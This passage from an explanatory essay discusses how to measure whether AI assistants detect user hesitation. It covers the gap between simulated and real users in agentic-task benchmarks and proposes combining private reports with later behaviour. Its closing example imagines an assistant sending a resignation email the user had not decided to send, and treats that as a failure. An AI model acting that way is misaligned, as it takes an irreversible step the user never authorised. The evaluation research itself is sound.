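Researchers could instead look at what she did next. If she recalled the email within a minute, she probably hadn't wanted it sent. Later behavior is easy to record at scale and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But she may have been willing when she said yes and learned something new afterward. She may also have left a mistake alone because it was too late or too awkward to fix.

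When a simulated user follows a script, the tester knows exactly whether that user is meant to be hesitant, but real people may show hesitation differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, did so in 3.0%. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. A test that used GPT-4o as the user would therefore contain too many hedges and almost none of the curt replies that can also signal reluctance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

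More realistic instructions may not be enough to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to those people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Their study also shows that an automatic check of whether an agent completed its task can conflict with participants' own judgment. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. They may have been too generous in some cases, but in others the check may have rejected an acceptable solution.

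A practical compromise is to compare many models with simulated users and then repeat a smaller set of conversations with people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, to see whether the models still rank in the same order. Researchers could combine each person's private report during the conversation with what that person did in the following days. Where the report and the later behavior agree, researchers can score misses and false alarms with some confidence.

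Where they conflict, or where she reported being undecided, she may not have had a settled wish for the assistant to detect. Researchers should leave those cases out of the hit and false-alarm rates and check only whether the assistant left her able to choose either way. If she hadn't decided about resigning, the assistant would pass if it left the email in her drafts and fail if it sent it.
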